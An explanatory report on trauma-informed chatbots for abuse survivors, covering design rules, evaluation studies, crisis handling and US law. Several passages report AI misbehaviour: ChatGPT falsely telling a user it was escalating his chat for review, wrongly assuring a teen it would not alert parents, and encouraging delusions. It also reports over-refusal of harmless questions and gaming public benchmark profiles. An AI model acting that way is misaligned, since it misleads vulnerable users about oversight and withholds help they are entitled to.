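One woman told Vogt and colleagues how she wanted a chatbot to behave: "Point out, but don't push!" She had not felt forced when people helped her, because they had simply presented her with possibilities.

Survivor AI shows how a designer can build in transparency and choice. Before the user begins, Chayn's *Building your takedown letter* lists the five steps, from choosing the platform to reviewing the finished letter. Chayn tells users to share only what they feel comfortable with, and they can change the letter before they send it. According to Rossi and colleagues, the tool also shows which steps involve a language model. Choice is fairly easy to guarantee in a form, where users can leave a box empty, but in conversation a chatbot may reword a question the user has ignored and ask it again.

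A specification for conversation could therefore contain a few plain rules:

- Ask only for information the task needs, and give the reason if it isn't obvious.
- Treat silence or a change of subject as a refusal, and don't repeat the question.
- Ask before giving advice that the user hasn't requested.
- When the user wants to stop, stop, without a further question to keep the conversation going.

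Testers can play users who dodge a question, change the subject or say goodbye, and read how the chatbot replies. The tests need long conversations, because a model may respect a refusal at first but return to the subject twenty messages later. The rules also need an exception for immediate danger, though people disagree about how far a chatbot may override a user's choice in that case.

A chatbot can ask permission too often. Someone who writes "what should I do?" has already asked for advice, and asking whether they want it only delays it. In one study that Kollig and colleagues reviewed, a user said that specific, practical advice would make them feel empowered. Some of the women in Europe also wanted direct questions and encouragement, including reminders after a break-up of why they had left. Such a reminder would be welcome to a woman who had asked for it in advance, but pushy if the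 chatbot had decided by itself that the relationship should end.

Real choice also requires alternatives. A clinic can offer a different clinician or another appointment, but a chatbot can offer to put the user in touch with a person only if a service with available staff exists. Vogt and colleagues acknowledge that AinoAid can't help where there is no such service. Since closing Little Window, Chayn has offered one-to-one chats with a trained human team.

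### Collaboration and mutuality

A chatbot comes closest to sharing decisions when it works towards the user's goal, shows how it understands the situation and invites correction. Inviting correction matters because models can misread people in predictable ways. Holden describes a tool that the Japanese researcher Sachiko Kita built to classify how far survivors had recovered. Kita ran it on interviews with 17 survivors, and its classifications agreed very poorly with those of trained interviewers. When someone described overwhelming pain and ended on one hopeful sentence, the tool tended to classify them as hopeful.

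Kita's tool only sorted transcripts, but a chatbot that made the same error would tell a desperate person that things seemed to be improving. Testers could check for this with bleak messages that end on a brighter note. To summarise well, the chatbot would include the worst thing the user had written as well as the best, and ask the user whether the summary was right.

Follow-up questions need more care. Some researchers in the review by Kollig and colleagues recommend them to encourage users to vent. After a user discloses abuse, the chatbot's questions should be about what the user wants now, not the abuse itself, unless present safety depends on the answer.

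Memory is harder because survivors want opposite things from it. Some of the women in Europe wanted to save conversations to show professionals, so they wouldn't have to repeat their story. The interviewees also stressed that a chatbot must leave no digital traces. The same woman might want a record when she sees a lawyer but need there to be none when her partner picks up her phone. Saving nothing about abuse unless the user asks would meet both needs, if she can also see and delete what the app has kept. To test this, someone can mention abuse in one conversation, ask for a recipe in the next, and check that the chatbot doesn't bring up the abuse.

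None of this shares power in SAMHSA's sense, because users cannot negotiate with a model about its rules. Only the organisation behind it can share power, by involving survivors in the design. Chayn consulted 70 survivors from more than 20 countries about Survivor AI, and 39 took part in a session to test it. Chayn's *A framework for building trauma-informed, survivor-centered LLM products* offers other organisations questions to discuss while they design and evaluate their own tools. These questions may well lead to better products, but they don't give outside testers criteria for passing or failing a tool.

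### Peer support

A chatbot cannot provide peer support, because it has not lived through trauma. Few chatbot designers have tried to apply this principle. Of the 38 papers in the scoping review, three described features meant to help users find support from other people, and none of the three reported whether the features helped.

Survivors want peer support. People in Hong Kong told Hui and colleagues that they wanted volunteers who had been through domestic violence themselves, and a discussion forum with moderators to stop members from attacking or triggering one another. They also wanted to read how others were doing years later. One objected that robots "haven't experienced anything firsthand". A woman in the European interviews suggested short accounts from other survivors for each kind of violence, so that users would know they were not alone.

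A language model could invent a survivor's story with a hopeful ending, and the reader would take courage from something that never happened. A specification should therefore forbid invented testimony and any hint of shared experience, such as "those of us who have been through this". It could allow real accounts that are published with the survivors' consent and quoted without changes. Software can compare each quotation with the original, and testers can check for claims of shared experience by asking the chatbot whether it has ever been hurt or knows anyone who has.

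A chatbot can also help someone seek support from a person. According to eWeek's *ChatGPT as a First Step in Reporting Organised and Ritual Abuse*, British support services have heard from survivors who said ChatGPT had referred them. Charities and police experts say some had used it to put into words things they had struggled for years to say aloud. These reports come only from people who called, so they leave out anyone who told a chatbot and then felt no need to tell anyone else, or who got a bad reply and gave up.

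### Cultural, historical and gender issues

Some cultural mistakes are factual errors. One person in Hong Kong worried that a chatbot might give a helpline number that can't be dialled from there, and others complained that existing websites often described services in Taiwan. AinoAid asks users for their country and then, separately, for their language. Hussain and Spencer warn against guessing one from the other, since a user may be a migrant or belong to a minority. Testers can send a chatbot the same message from several countries and ring the numbers it gives.

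Vocabulary is more difficult because, as Hussain and Spencer found, most people facing domestic abuse don't type that term. They ask why their husband hurts them, or how to make a mother-in-law approve of them. Speakers of Arabic, Hindi, Urdu and Bangla often switched to English to write about sexual assault, perhaps because taboos had kept them from learning the words in their own language. A classifier that looks for textbook terms will miss many of these messages. A test set should use survivors' own phrasing, with their permission, instead of a developer's idea of it.

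The chatbot's choice of words also matters. Of the 36 people in Hong Kong, 17 called themselves survivors, 11 victims and eight both, so either label would be wrong for some of them. The women in Europe advised that a chatbot open with broad questions and avoid the word "violence". Yet people in both groups also wanted help to recognise what had happened to them, and those in Hong Kong asked for clear definitions of each kind of abuse. A workable rule would be to use the person's own words at first but answer plainly if they ask whether something was abuse, since avoiding the word at that point could sound like doubt.

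Testers can check for bias by changing only one detail in a message, so that a man describes what his wife did, or a woman what her mother did. The replies should show the same belief in the user's account and offer equally suitable help. This test is realistic because 20 of the 36 people in Hong Kong had suffered violence from a parent, so a chatbot that assumed the abuser was a husband would have misunderstood most of the group.

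Historical harm is the hardest part to translate into chatbot behaviour. A hospital that once mistreated a community can apologise, change its practices and hire from that community, but changing a chatbot's tone of voice repairs nothing. Making the chatbot look like a member of the community is a poor substitute. Kollig and colleagues describe a chatbot in New Zealand whose designers gave it an animated face meant to look part Māori and part European. One participant felt represented, but the designers did not formally evaluate the choice. In another study, an avatar of the user's own race seemed to build trust but made some people less willing to disclose. A face that suggests membership of a community also comes close to feigning shared experience, which a chatbot should avoid.

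### One disclosure, three replies

Suppose a man asks a general-purpose chatbot to help him tell his sister that he won't be at their father's seventieth birthday party. He mentions that his father used to hit him when he was a boy, and that his sister doesn't know.

A cautious reply says "I'm so sorry", explains that the chatbot can't help with situations involving abuse, urges the user to see a therapist and gives the number of a helpline in another country.

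In an intimate reply, the chatbot tells the user that it knows exactly how much this hurts and will always be there for him. It asks what his father did and how old he was when it started, and it tells him that his sister deserves the truth.

In a practical reply, the chatbot tells the user that his father should never have hit him. It drafts a short, friendly message that gives no reason for his absence, and offers to write another version if he wants to tell his sister more. It adds that he needn't explain anything further for either version.

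| Requirement | Cautious | Intimate | Practical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not doubt or blame him | Met | Met | Met |
| Helps with what he asked for | Not met | Not met | Met |
| Asks for no unnecessary detail about the abuse | Met | Not met | Met |
| Gives no advice he didn't request | Not met | Not met | Met |
| Claims no feelings or experience of its own | Debatable | Not met | Met |
| Any helpline it gives works where he lives | Not met | None given | None given |
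| Says who can read the conversation | Not met | Not met | Not met |

All three replies fail the last requirement, but a paragraph on data storage would be out of place in a message about a birthday party. That information belongs in the interface or at the start of the conversation, so a tester has to examine the whole product, not just the reply. "I'm so sorry" is debatable because some judges will read it as ordinary politeness and others as a claim to feel something. The specification would need a rule on this for scoring to be consistent.

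Adding up the rows would also be misleading. The cautious reply does better than the intimate one on this list mainly because it does so little, and it leaves the man without a message to send.

The practical reply has its own weaknesses. It acknowledges the abuse in only one sentence, which some people would find brisk, particularly if they had never told anyone before. The research on human listeners makes a short acknowledgement defensible, but nobody has shown that its findings apply to chatbots. The reply also doesn't ask whether he is safe now. He is an adult describing his childhood and has given no sign of present danger, so asking would distract him from what he came for.

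If he had added that his father had started waiting outside his flat, the same reply would fail on safety. The chatbot would have good reason to ask about his current situation and to warn him, before he messages his sister, that she may pass the message on.

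## Can trauma-informed behaviour be measured?

A rule such as "claim no feelings of your own" helps a tester only if two people who read the same reply usually agree on whether it follows the rule. But judges can agree and still be wrong about what helps users. So far researchers have relied on users, experts and other language models as judges.

### Asking users

In *Trauma-informed conversational agents for mental health*, Lu, Guha and colleagues (2026) surveyed 606 adults who had a history of mental health concerns and had used at least one mental health chatbot. Among them, 62.9% reported past abuse and 71.3% reported past household dysfunction. Participants answered up to 59 questions about the chatbot they had used most recently or most often. Of the 606, 92.9% called their chatbot trauma-informed, and 92.6% would recommend it to someone with a history of trauma.

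The survey also asked people to rate statements based on SAMHSA's principles from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Lu and colleagues analysed the ratings with factor analysis, which finds groups of statements that people tend to answer alike. For example, if people who agree with one statement about privacy also agree with the others, while their answers about peer support vary separately, privacy and peer support count as two factors. The researchers repeatedly removed the weakest statement and reran the analysis until 18 statements remained. These formed five groups, which they named trust and transparency, data safety, empowerment, peer support, and cultural sensitivity.

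The statements about collaboration did not form their own group. They mostly joined those about empowerment and trust, perhaps because users can't really share decisions with a chatbot and so don't distinguish collaboration from feeling respected. Safety narrowed to data safety. However, the researchers chose the group names, and some fit loosely. The statement most closely tied to "cultural sensitivity" is about avoiding words that might trigger the user. The one most closely tied to "trust and transparency" is that the chatbot responds in a way that meets the user's expectations, which is close to asking whether the user is satisfied.

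Lu and colleagues then looked at which of five factors predicted whether people would answer "yes" when asked if the chatbot was trauma-informed. Trust was the strongest predictor. Each extra point on its five-point scale multiplied the odds of a "yes" by 3.89, compared with 1.97 for empowerment and 1.73 for peer support. Because the odds were already about 13 to 1, multiplying them by 3.89 only raises the share of people answering "yes" from 93% to 98%.

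People who used a chatbot mainly for convenience, or who rated their smartphone skills highly, had lower odds of answering "yes" (odds ratios of 0.33 and 0.38). Lu and colleagues suggest that such users care more about efficiency or are more sceptical of automated sympathy. People who had been involved with child services had almost ten times the odds of answering "yes", but the interval ran from 1.66 to 56.79, so the true association could be modest or very large.

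These results are fragile because almost everyone approved. Only about 43 people answered "no", and the final model had at least six predictors, so there were at most about seven "no" answers per predictor. A few different answers could have changed which predictors appeared to matter. The peer support result is also odd, since Kollig and colleagues found that very few chatbots had any features for it. Some participants may have agreed with every favourable statement.

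Recruitment may explain some of the approval. Lu and colleagues found 488 of the 606 participants through Clickworker, a site where people do small tasks for money, and paid everyone $10. The survey checked for bots and inattention, but these checks can't detect attentive people who answer favourably out of politeness. All 113 people recruited through social media called their chatbot trauma-informed, which would be surprising for almost any product and suggests that the posts reached enthusiasts. Three of the five psychiatric patients recruited through a hospital system's online portal said "yes", but five is far too few for a comparison. Of the whole sample, 17.5% had tried their chatbot only once.

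Lu and colleagues report an excellent fit between the five factors and the data, but they tested the factors on the same answers they had used to find them. They had kept the 18 statements that grouped neatly in this sample, so a good fit was likely even if some of the grouping was due to chance. They acknowledge this and call for a test on new people. They could also have found the factors in a random half of the sample and tested them in the other half.

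The survey is some guide to what users associate with good care, but a question that 93% of people answer the same way is little help in telling a good chatbot from a bad one. The more specific statements were somewhat more useful, with favourable answers 75.2% of the time. But even honest and attentive users can't report a danger they haven't noticed. Someone who receives clear, friendly instructions for removing a stalker's tracking app may give the chatbot top marks without realising that removing the app could alert the stalker.

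### Asking experts

Experts are more likely to notice such a danger. In September 2025, Tabassum and colleagues put 50 questions from victims of technology-facilitated abuse to GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the two survivor chatbots, HopeChat and Ruth, and collected 250 replies. Three coders read every reply. Two had backgrounds in social work and experience of victim advocacy, and the third was a computer scientist with training in victim advocacy.

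The coders rated each reply from 1 to 5 on empathy and on "voice and choice", meaning whether it offered safe options and left decisions to the user. They also recorded whether each reply showed bias (such as stereotypes or victim-blaming), took account of risks such as escalation, and told the user where to get help.

The two specialised chatbots did worst on empathy, with nearly 90% of Ruth's replies and about 80% of HopeChat's rated 1 or 2. Gemini did best, though only 38% of its replies were rated 4 or 5. GPT-5 did best on voice and choice, with 59% of its replies rated 4 or 5, while 74% of Ruth's were rated 1 or 2. Ruth also ignored risk most often, in 44% of its replies. Few replies from any system directed the user to a specific service.

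Bias was rare but could be subtle. HopeChat told one user that an ex-partner might find her new account, "especially if you haven't taken steps to protect your privacy". When asked about hidden cameras, Claude first suggested that feeling watched might reflect a mental health condition. A user might not see either response as biased but could still feel blamed or disbelieved.

Two coders also checked the replies for damaging guidance, and their results show how a single score can mislead. HopeChat had the lowest rate, at 12%, compared with 26% for GPT-5. But more than half of HopeChat's replies contained no substantive technical guidance, so it had fewer opportunities to give dangerous advice. With only 50 replies per system, the intervals also overlap (6% to 24% for HopeChat and 16% to 40% for GPT-5).

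The trauma-informed scores are more trustworthy if the coders agreed before they discussed their differences. Tabassum and colleagues report two measures of agreement, Krippendorff's alpha and Gwet's AC1. Both correct for chance agreement, and both range from 0 for agreement no better than chance to 1 for perfect agreement. Researchers often want at least 0.70.

| What the coders judged | Alpha | AC1 |
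|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.63 | not reported |
| Voice and choice | 0.36 | not reported |
| Bias | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| Attention to risk | 0.27 | 0.71 |
| Information about support | 0.70 | 0.75 |

By alpha, the coders barely agreed about bias. By AC1, they agreed almost perfectly.

### How agreement can look both poor and excellent

Suppose two coders rate 250 replies for bias. Both say "no bias" for 240 replies and both say "bias" for two. They differ on the remaining eight, with each coder flagging four that the other doesn't. They agree on 242 replies, or 96.8%.

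The coders' high agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because each flagged only six replies, or 2.4%. Two coders who each attached six "bias" labels at random would be expected to agree on 95.3% of replies (0.976 × 0.976 + 0.024 × 0.024), because both would usually say "no bias".

Cohen's kappa, a close relative of alpha for two coders, measures how far the coders got from chance agreement towards perfect agreement:

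kappa = (0.968 − 0.953) / (1 − 0.953) ≈ 0.32

AC1 uses the same formula but estimates chance differently. It assumes that coders guess only on difficult cases, and treats such cases as rare when nearly all the labels are the same. Chance agreement then comes to 2 × 0.024 × 0.976, or 4.7%:

AC1 = (0.968 − 0.047) / (1 − 0.047) ≈ 0.97

The two statistics diverge because most replies received the same label. If half the replies had been biased and the coders had still disagreed on eight, both would have been about 0.94. Tabassum and colleagues had a more extreme case when they checked how well a language model had extracted questions from victims' posts. On one criterion, which 90% of the posts met, kappa was −0.04, slightly worse than chance, and AC1 was 0.83.

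Which statistic matters depends on what the tester wants to know. The high AC1 supports the conclusion that biased replies were rare, but the low alpha should make a developer cautious about using the coders' flags to find and fix those replies. In the illustration, the two coders flagged ten replies between them but agreed on only two, and a second pair might well produce a different list. Testers could get a better estimate of agreement by adding replies written to blame the victim, which would give coders more cases to find.

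The dominance of one label explains much less of the poor agreement about risk. Calculated from the two statistics, the rate at which any two coders disagreed was roughly 4% of replies for bias, much as in the illustration, but roughly 21% for attention to risk. Even people with training in advocacy evidently find it hard to judge whether a reply includes enough warning before it suggests blocking someone.

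The study reports only alpha for voice and choice, but the ratings were fairly spread out, so the low alpha probably reflects real disagreement. The definition requires coders to judge the options offered and respect for the user's autonomy together. One coder might reward a reply for listing five options, while another might mark it down for its bossy tone. The gap between GPT-5 and Ruth is probably large enough to remain despite such disagreement, but smaller gaps might not be.

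The coders agreed most on support information, where they mainly had to check whether the reply named an outside service. This suggests that narrow requirements, such as not repeating a question the user has ignored, would be easier to score than broad ones such as "preserves autonomy". A yes-or-no format alone isn't enough, since the coders agreed less on attention to risk, which was also a yes-or-no question.

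Tabassum and colleagues also asked each question in a new session and scored a single reply, so their method could not detect a chatbot that accepts a user's refusal and asks again later. Scoring long conversations would take experts far more time, which is the main reason to use a language model instead.

### Using a model as the judge

The best-documented attempt is VERA-MH, short for Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health, from the mental health company Spring Health. It tests how chatbots respond to people who may be suicidal. One language model plays a user, following a written profile, and talks to the chatbot under test. A second model then rates the conversation on five points:

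- whether the chatbot noticed signs of risk
- whether it asked about them directly
- whether it guided the user towards human help
- whether it was supportive
- whether it kept to the limits of what AI should do.

The first version worked badly. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) compared the judge's ratings with those of 15 clinicians. The ratings matched only 41% of the time on whether the chatbot had asked about suicide and 60% of the time on whether it had been supportive, including matches due to chance. The judge was more lenient than the clinicians, whose own ratings were inconsistent.

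The team then rewrote the scoring guide as a list of specific items and trained the clinicians to use it. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, tested the revised guide on 90 simulated conversations, each rated independently by three of six clinicians. Agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.77 among the clinicians and 0.81 between their majority verdict and the judge model, GPT-4o. Three other judge models scored between 0.77 and 0.82.

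A majority verdict is easier to match than individual clinicians' ratings because it removes some of their quirks, so the judge's agreement with it does not show that the judge agreed with clinicians better than they agreed with one another. When Bentley and colleagues treated GPT-4o as one more rater alongside the clinicians, overall alpha was 0.76, almost the same as for the clinicians alone. This is still good agreement, and far better than on most of the trauma-informed dimensions in the abuse study, but Bentley's clinicians had narrower questions and had practised together.

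Each judge model was also very consistent across five ratings of the same conversations, with alphas of 0.92 to 0.98. But the judges caught only 77% to 85% of the cases that a majority of clinicians rated "high potential for harm", so a developer who relied on a judge alone would miss roughly one in five of the worst failures.

*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version, in which the judge answers up to 35 questions, most of them yes or no. The questions for each point start with the most serious failures. A "yes" settles the rating for that point, and the judge moves on to the next. A chatbot gets the top rating only if the judge finds no failure. The developer can therefore see which failure lowered the rating. Belli and colleagues credit the item-by-item approach with improving agreement, though the training probably helped too.

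A drawback of this approach is that clinicians who disagree about one item can give the same conversation the best and worst ratings. This was the most common kind of disagreement in the validation study, and the clinicians might have agreed about nearly everything else in those conversations.

There are several reasons not to lean too heavily on the 0.81:

- All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, and the researchers are employees who own shares in it. Clinicians who share an employer's policies on risk may agree with one another more than outsiders would.
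- The figure comes from an earlier version with ten user profiles, and the current one has 100.
- The simulated users were often unconvincing. Clinicians gave their way of communicating an average of 2.9 out of 5 for realism. How openly the users disclosed suicidal thoughts matched their instructions in only 36.5% of ratings, so the test may not properly cover people who only hint.
- The profiles are public, so a developer could train a chatbot to do well with those users in particular.

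Whether a model favours its own replies is harder to assess. GPT-4o agreed most with the clinicians' majority when it judged conversations with GPT-4o (0.92) and least when it judged those with Gemini 3 (0.71). But the clinicians also agreed with one another most about GPT-4o, perhaps because its replies were easier to rate. Bentley and colleagues sensibly recommend using several judges and not using a model as the only judge of its own replies.

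VERA-MH also measures something narrower than trauma-informed care. It penalises blaming or shaming the user, as a trauma-informed test would. But none of its five points covers privacy, unwanted reminders of an earlier disclosure, or asking permission before giving advice. It also assesses only the text of the conversation, which excludes pop-ups and any handover to a person.

Tabassum and colleagues used language models to judge simpler qualities, such as whether a reply was relevant, but had people do the trauma-informed scoring because it depended on subtle context. VERA-MH's results don't show that this choice was wrong. A model can learn to apply a standard that clinicians agree on, but where experts disagree, as they did about voice and choice, it is unclear what a model judge should match. It might consistently match one coder's habits, which would make its scores seem more precise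 than they are.

### Measuring similarity to a model's answer

Some automated tests compare each reply with an ideal one instead of using a judge. BN, Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *The Pursuit of Empathy*, used this method on eight small language models, which can run on a user's own device. The researchers created 10,000 short exchanges in which an invented person with PTSD describes a problem and receives a sympathetic reply. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the ideal replies, and a co-author who is a psychologist specialising in PTSD reviewed the material. The researchers then trained the small models on these exchanges.

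After training, the small models' replies were more similar to the ideal ones, but people didn't consistently find them more empathetic. When 116 members of the public rated some of the replies, the untrained version of a model won 26 comparisons and the trained version won 22. BN and colleagues accept that similarity to the ideal replies is an incomplete measure of empathy.

One of their examples suggests why. A man says he sometimes feels angry at "her" for leaving him alone. The ideal reply calls anger a normal part of grief and recommends a support group for widowers. A small model also told him that anger was natural, but then asked whether he had talked to her about his feelings. Because both replies accept his anger and encourage him to talk to someone, the second could easily earn credit for similarity even though it suggests that a widower talk to his dead wife.

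BN and colleagues screened participants partly by how closely their ratings matched a language model's, so the human ratings were not fully independent of AI either. The screening may have removed careless people, but it may also have removed careful people whose idea of empathy differed from the model's. Claude's own replies beat the small models' in 72 of 96 comparisons. They may well have been better, but the screening makes that result less convincing.

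The same circularity affects Stanford AIMS Lab's *Thousand Voices of Trauma*, a benchmark based on 3,000 artificial prolonged exposure therapy conversations. Eight language models rate how intense the client's emotions are at each stage, and the benchmark scores them against the ratings of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also wrote the conversations. A model would therefore lose marks for differing from Claude even where its ratings were more accurate.

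### Tests designed around survivors

Survivors have had little part in this scoring. Holden describes a plan by Our Wave, an American organisation for survivors of sexual harm, for a benchmark of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in which survivors would review the replies. It would test how the chatbots handle a crisis, whether they treat people of different backgrounds equally well, and how they respond to someone who hasn't yet named what happened to them. The proposed criteria include accuracy, trauma-informed language and avoidance of harm.

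In June 2026 the project was still in its "early stages". Our Wave's blog, *Making Waves*, listed no results among its posts up to mid-July. If the benchmark goes ahead, the organisers will have to decide what to do when survivors disagree with one another or with clinicians. Low agreement among survivors (a low alpha) wouldn't necessarily mean the test was faulty, because people who have lived through similar events can want different things from a reply. If most survivors liked a reply but a few found it unbearable, an average score would hide that disagreement.

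A smaller project for social work, *Trauma-Informed AI Care Evaluation*, has drafted nine behaviours to score but has published no results. Some look easy to judge, such as asking for consent before asking a question. Coders may disagree about others, as they did about voice and choice. For example, one behaviour requires validation that is "grounded" and not "templated sympathy", but a sentence that one person finds formulaic may help another.

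### Whether users fare better later

All these methods score a conversation or a user's opinion of it. None tracks whether users' symptoms improved, whether they found help, or whether an abusive partner discovered what they had been doing. Bentley and colleagues say it is not yet known whether VERA-MH scores predict what happens to real users. Tabassum and colleagues did not measure what victims did with the advice or what harm resulted.

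To find out whether the scored behaviour affects how users fare, researchers would have to assign users at random to versions of a chatbot that differ in that behaviour. Scoring real conversations and contacting the users some months later would not be enough, because people in the worst situations could receive lower-scoring replies and also fare worse for other reasons.

Such a study would be slow and expensive, whereas Belli and colleagues estimate that a full run of VERA-MH costs about $220. The chatbot might also change before the results came in. Tabassum and colleagues tested GPT-5 in September 2025, and by May 2026 Belli and colleagues were testing GPT-5.4. A trial would therefore be more useful if it tested a rule that developers could apply to later models, such as never asking uninvited for details of abuse, rather than one product as a whole.

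## What do chatbots do now when a user is in danger, and does it help?

When someone tells ChatGPT or Claude that they want to die, the chatbot replies, and other software may also display a helpline, save a note for later conversations or alert a parent. Each step can fail separately, so a kind and sensible reply doesn't show that the rest of the system worked.

### From detection to helpline

On Claude.ai, the consumer version of Anthropic's chatbot, a classifier scans conversations as they happen. Anthropic said in December 2025 that the classifier looks for signs of suicidal thoughts and for fiction centred on suicide or self-harm. The company's published protocol on suicide and self-harm also lists people who want advice on helping someone else. When the classifier flags a conversation, a banner offers an online chat with a trained person, a phone line or a list of services for the user's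 country. The list comes from ThroughLine, which maintains a network of checked helplines in more than 170 countries, so the number should at least work where the user lives. People writing fiction about suicide or self-harm will also see the banner, but they can ignore it and continue the conversation.

Anthropic uses training and the system prompt (the operator's hidden instructions) to get Claude to respond with compassion and point people towards helplines, professionals or people they trust. OpenAI has similar aims for ChatGPT.

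OpenAI also looks for danger across separate conversations, because a question that looks harmless on its own may not be, given what the same person wrote the day before. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier warning signs. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern, but it still saves information about disclosures without the user asking it to. The notes scored an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations, so some contain mistakes, and OpenAI doesn't mention any way for users to read or correct them.

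A chatbot may also switch a user in distress to a different model partway through a conversation. In September 2025 OpenAI announced that it would send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it replies. This may produce better answers, but an abrupt change of manner halfway through a disclosure could be unsettling.

Some Claude models can end a conversation, but when Anthropic introduced this feature, it told Claude not to use it if someone might be about to harm themselves or others. Anthropic developed the feature while exploring whether AI models might have a welfare of their own, and ETCentric's *New Anthropic Safety Updates Focus on Claude’s Well-Being* describes it as intended for rare, extreme cases.

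### Partial answers instead of refusal

A chatbot that refuses to discuss suicide fails a father who wants to know which warning signs to look for in his daughter, and it ends the conversation with a person who has just admitted to suicidal thoughts. Refusal is the easiest rule to write, but companies have moved towards partial answers for these reasons. Under OpenAI's "safe completion" approach, ChatGPT refuses the dangerous part of a request and answers the rest cautiously. It should never give instructions for suicide or self-harm, but it can keep talking to the person who asked for them. Anthropic worked with ThroughLine to make Claude's replies about self-harm more nuanced than a simple refusal.

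In 2025, chatbots differed considerably in which questions about suicide they would answer directly. For *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment*, McBain and colleagues (2025) put 30 such questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, 100 times each. Thirteen clinicians had ranked the questions by how dangerous a direct answer would be. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the safest questions directly and never the most dangerous ones, but were inconsistent in between. Gemini answered far fewer questions directly, and the ones it didn't answer directly included some harmless questions about statistics.

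Claude, at least, now seems to rarely refuse harmless questions outright. In its September 2026 system card (a report on a new model's abilities and risks), Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 on harmless questions about suicide and self-harm in seven languages. The model refused none of them without a system prompt, and 0.45% with the one used on Claude.ai. However, the test counts a reply as a refusal only if the model declined to engage, so a vague answer with a helpline attached would pass even if the father learned nothing from it.

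Partial answers can also reveal too much. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave harmless replies to 94.7% of harmful requests of all kinds, slightly below Claude Opus 5's 96.3%. Most of the gap came from questions about illegal drugs, where Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request but then supply closely related practical detail, often while discouraging drug use. Anthropic says it deliberately grades these replies strictly. Partial answers are harder to score than refusals, partly because a drug worker might approve of some of them as harm reduction. With the Claude.ai system prompt, Fable 5.1's rate of harmless replies rose to 99.5%.

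### Age checks, alerts and human review

Companies disagree about whether young people should use their chatbots. Anthropic requires users of Claude.ai to be 18, uses a classifier to flag anyone who mentions being younger, and disables accounts that it confirms belong to minors. A 16-year-old who gives her age while asking for help could therefore lose her account. Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters, stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations in November 2025. Google began letting children under 13 use Gemini through accounts their parents manage.

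Meta still uses something closer to a refusal with teenagers. A spokesperson told Education Week (2025) that the company's chatbots are trained not to have "age-inappropriate" discussions with teens about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, and to connect them with expert support instead. How restrictive this is depends on which discussions Meta considers inappropriate.

OpenAI lets people use ChatGPT from age 13 and puts those it believes are under 18 into a restricted version. It estimates age from signs such as when people use the account and what they discuss. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, a 2026 assessment by an American nonprofit that rates technology for children, found that this method often failed. Over many days, OpenAI never moved testers who had registered as adults to the restricted version, even after they wrote that they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it.

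Parents can link their account to a teenager's and receive an alert if OpenAI's systems detect a serious risk. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025 and added alerts about eating disorders in August 2026. Adults have had a voluntary equivalent since May 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the steps:

1. The user names one adult, who has a week to accept.
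2. If automated systems later detect a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways for the user to start the conversation first.
3. Trained reviewers look at the case, ideally within an hour.
4. If they agree that the risk may be serious, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up and encouraging them to check in. It includes no details of the chat.

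The user chooses the contact while well and can remove that person at any time, which is close to the advance planning that Elliott and Fallot recommend. A teenager cannot choose a different adult in the same way. Whether a company should ever alert someone without the user's consent is a separate question.

Human review limits how many alerts a company can send. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that could not keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages. This may not be the group that reviews Trusted Contact cases. For those, OpenAI promises only that it will "strive" to meet its one-hour target.

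Chatbots can also mislead users about whether anyone will be alerted. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analysed the transcripts of a man whose delusions ChatGPT had encouraged for nearly a month. When he wanted to report this to OpenAI, ChatGPT falsely told him that it was escalating the conversation for internal review. In September 2026, Common Sense Media recorded ChatGPT assuring a tester posing as a 16-year-old that it wouldn't contact the parents, although the account was linked to a parent and alerts were on. A developer could easily check for such errors by asking the chatbot who will be alerted, using accounts with different settings.

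### What the law requires

California's SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to companion chatbots. It defines these as systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, a definition that may be broad enough to cover general-purpose assistants. An operator must have a protocol for preventing content that promotes suicide or self-harm, publish that protocol on its website, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Anthropic's protocol has headings on detection, referral and evidence-based methods, and is presumably at least partly a response to this law. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, its chatbot must remind the user every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue.

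From July 2027, operators must also tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year. This count will go up if a chatbot reaches more people in danger, but also if it shows a crisis banner to more people who aren't, such as novelists working on a story. The count won't show whether anyone contacted the service.

New York's law on AI companions took effect slightly earlier, on November 5, 2025. It too requires operators to detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service. The chatbot must tell every user, not only minors, that it isn't human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours as it continues. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Neither state requires a company to alert a relative or have a person read the conversation.

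Other states have restricted AI therapy. Since August 2025, Illinois has prohibited companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it, and that professional may not leave therapeutic conversations or decisions to the software. Fines can reach $10,000 per violation. Nevada forbids companies from presenting an AI system as able to provide mental health care. Utah permits mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI and limits what operators can do with users' data. These laws mainly affect products sold as therapy and apply less to general-purpose assistants that people confide in.

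The federal government has done more inquiry than rule-making. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Character.AI's owner and Google's parent Alphabet, to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit harm to children.

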